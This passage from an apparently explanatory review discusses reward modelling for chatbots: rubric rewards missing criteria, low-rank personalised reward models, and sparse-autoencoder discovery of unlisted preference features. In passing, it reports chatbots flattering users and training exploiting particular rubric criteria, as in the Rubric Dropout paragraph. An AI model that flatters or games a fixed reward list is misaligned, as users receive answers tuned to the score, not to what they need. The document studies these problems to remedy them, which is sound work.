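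The size of the harm varied. In science, overall quality fell by only 0.31 points with the stronger judge, but by 1.65 with the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version of the training only once, and they didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would prevent the decline. Language models also made the final judgments. The researchers had checked them against human experts on individual criteria, but the models could share a bias about overall quality.

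Researchers have proposed several remedies, but not all of them address missing criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides randomly selected criteria at each step of training, so the chatbot can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. This may discourage tricks that exploit particular criteria, but it can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

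The most direct remedy is to look for the missing criteria in people's overall preferences. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) extract qualities that affect an overall preference signal but aren't in the rubric, then add them to the rubric. In chat, science and medicine, this generally produced better answers than training on a single reward or adding several rewards together. They also found that some qualities already in the rubric got worse as the total score rose, so even a complete rubric would need a good way to combine the scores.

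Another option is to let the judge consider things that aren't on the list. In the best-performing version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge read the rubric but gave a single overall rating. A judge that notices the dangerous dose can then lower the score, although it may not.

### Fitting a new user with a few weights

A single reward model gives everyone the same scores. Low-rank reward models keep track of who made each comparison and learn a different reward for each person:

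rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ·φ(x, y), with φ(x, y) = A·e(x, y)

The matrix A turns the long embedding into a few shared features, perhaps eight, and wᵤ measures how much user u cares about each. The software learns the features and everyone's weights together, as in a recommender's matrix factorisation. For a new user, it freezes the features and fits only her weights, which may take a few dozen comparisons. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, developed this design at about the same time as Bose and colleagues.

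Suppose the shared features measure only how detailed and how formal an answer is, and a new user dislikes flattery. Two answers that are equally detailed and formal get the same score whatever her weights are, even if one of them flatters her. If flattering answers also tend to be informal, the weights learned from her choices will favor formality, and she will get overly formal answers, some of which still flatter her.

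In Haug and colleagues' terms, such a user has a high teaching risk, because A leaves out much of what she cares about. With eight shared features, at least 4,088 of the 4,096 directions in the embedding have no effect on anyone's score.

LoRe, Bose and colleagues' version, also requires that a user's weights not be negative and that they sum to one. With only one shared feature, everyone has the same reward, so LoRe can't represent a person who dislikes what others like. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of their choices, close to guessing, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe caught up when it had a second feature, which could represent the opposite taste.

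### Tests on people with unusual tastes

In their experiments with new users, none of these three teams clearly isolated a taste that was absent from the training data. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, their model predicted about 70% of those users' choices. But the new users judged answers by the same 13 properties as the training users, with different combinations of likes and dislikes. Similarly, most of Bose and colleagues' simulated users were new mixtures of ten existing reward models.

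In a somewhat harder test, Barreto and colleagues treated eight or ten reward models as the users and left one out of training each time. Their method usually matched or beat an ordinary reward model on the one left out. These reward models had all learned from human preferences and largely agreed, so the omitted one may not have reflected any preference that was missing from the training data.

Recruiting more raters makes the training data more likely to include a rare taste. If one person in 100 cares about a quality, a random group of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including nobody who does, and a group of 500 has a chance of less than 1%. Barreto and colleagues prove a related bound on the error for new users. The bound approaches zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it generally doesn't, however many comparisons each one makes.

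Including a few people with a rare taste may not be enough, because common tastes dominate training. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how accurately personalised reward models predict the choices of people with common and rare preferences. They tested three existing methods, which use a user's identity or past choices in other ways than LoRe does, and their own method, PAFO, on two benchmarks:

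| Method | Personal-LLM, common | Personal-LLM, rare | DSP, common | DSP, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 87% | 50% | 77% | 31% |
| GPO | 89% | 34% | 78% | 34% |
| P-RLHF | 89% | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| PAFO | 91% | 75% | 79% | 74% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a model that scores 31% or 34% is usually predicting the opposite of what these users want, probably because it has learned the majority's taste. PAFO first trains a separate model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce their judgments. The single model represents the rare preferences fairly well, so much of the earlier failure came from how training used the data. However, PAFO requires each user's group to be known during training, and it wouldn't help with a preference that no group has.

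Evidence that low-rank models help real people is weak. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices in PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A single reward model for everyone predicted 61%. But Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and LoRe's developers told them that a bug in preparing the data had affected those figures.

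Eldagla and colleagues then split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted this model to data from 200 people in Community Alignment, another large dataset of feedback on chatbots. The model was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from the shared part. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights was never more accurate than using the shared reward, and with five comparisons it was about one percentage point less accurate.

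The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM embeddings, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The participants may therefore have mostly agreed, their differences may have been too weak to detect, or their differences may have taken a form that the shared features couldn't express. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

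### Finding features that nobody listed

A developer who wants to add a missing criterion or feature first has to know what it is. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for it in the comparisons themselves, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers from a few entries in a dictionary. Their method has three steps:

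1. The software embeds both answers in a pair and subtracts one embedding from the other. The autoencoder learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference from about four of them. It doesn't see which answer people preferred.
2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the software discards the feature if the results don't match its values.
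3. A logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature affects people's choices, after accounting for the length of the answers.

The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, comparing them can't reveal whether someone would prefer a religious one. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to talk to chatbots about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment instructed one model to write answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content.

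The third step revealed some preferences that a developer might not want to teach. On LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, an answer that refused a request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and people often chose a toxic answer instead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the raters had asked, so they probably weren't opposed to sustainability itself. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

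Movva and colleagues found that, across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a fully trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers examined 47 predictive features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

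They also used the features to correct a reward model. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 9% to 46% (guessing would score 25%), with no loss on the other parts of the test.

In the Community Alignment dataset, the same approach found that most raters preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's weight on this one feature from up to 16 conversations improved predictions by about 1%. Eldagla and colleagues found no such gain in the same dataset, possibly because a single weight on a well-chosen feature is easier to estimate than a whole set of personal weights.

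The method can miss features too. It finds only differences that the embedding captures and that occur often enough to be among its 32 features. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the embeddings they used were unlikely to show whether an answer was right. Their features also missed a third of the predictable signal, which may include other qualities that matter to people.

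### Do large models already represent what people care about?

These results suggest that language models may not have the cup robot's problem. If a large model already represents flattery, honesty and nearly everything else people care about, few features are missing. The problem would then be that the feedback doesn't show which of the model's many features matter.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this view. The same three language models preferred the worse medical answers with the rubric and the better ones without it. They could detect the false claims and the padding, but the rubric gave those qualities little or no weight.

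Studies of networks' internal features support the same conclusion. *SparseRM* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to examine how a nine-billion-parameter language model represents true and false answers. Four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks, and a single final layer on top of such features could predict preferences accurately. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a feature for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. However, lists like these can't show which features a model lacks.

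A reward model may also be unable to use a concept that the original language model represents. Barreto and colleagues tried adapting an ordinary reward model to each new user by refitting only its final layer on ten comparisons. This worked no better than leaving the model unchanged, whereas their shared features helped. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ. But ten comparisons are very few for fitting a full-sized final layer, so the result is also consistent with the objection.

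The objection seems mostly right for a reward model whose whole network can change during training. If the model hasn't learned a quality that is visible in the text, it is more likely that the comparisons didn't isolate that quality than that the model can't represent it. People can teach the quality by comparing answers that differ in it and little else. More comparisons of the usual kind may not help, because sustainability and irrelevance, for example, would still occur together. The same causal confusion affected Tien and colleagues' robots.

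The objection is weaker for rubrics and low-rank models, where the network's knowledge can affect the score only through a short list of criteria or features. Researchers could measure how much this matters by training shared features on raters who ignore flattery, then adapting the model to users who care only about flattery. If refitting the users' weights on those features failed but adjusting the whole network on the same comparisons succeeded, the shared features would be the obstacle. If both failed, there might be too few comparisons, or the network might not represent flattery in a usable form.
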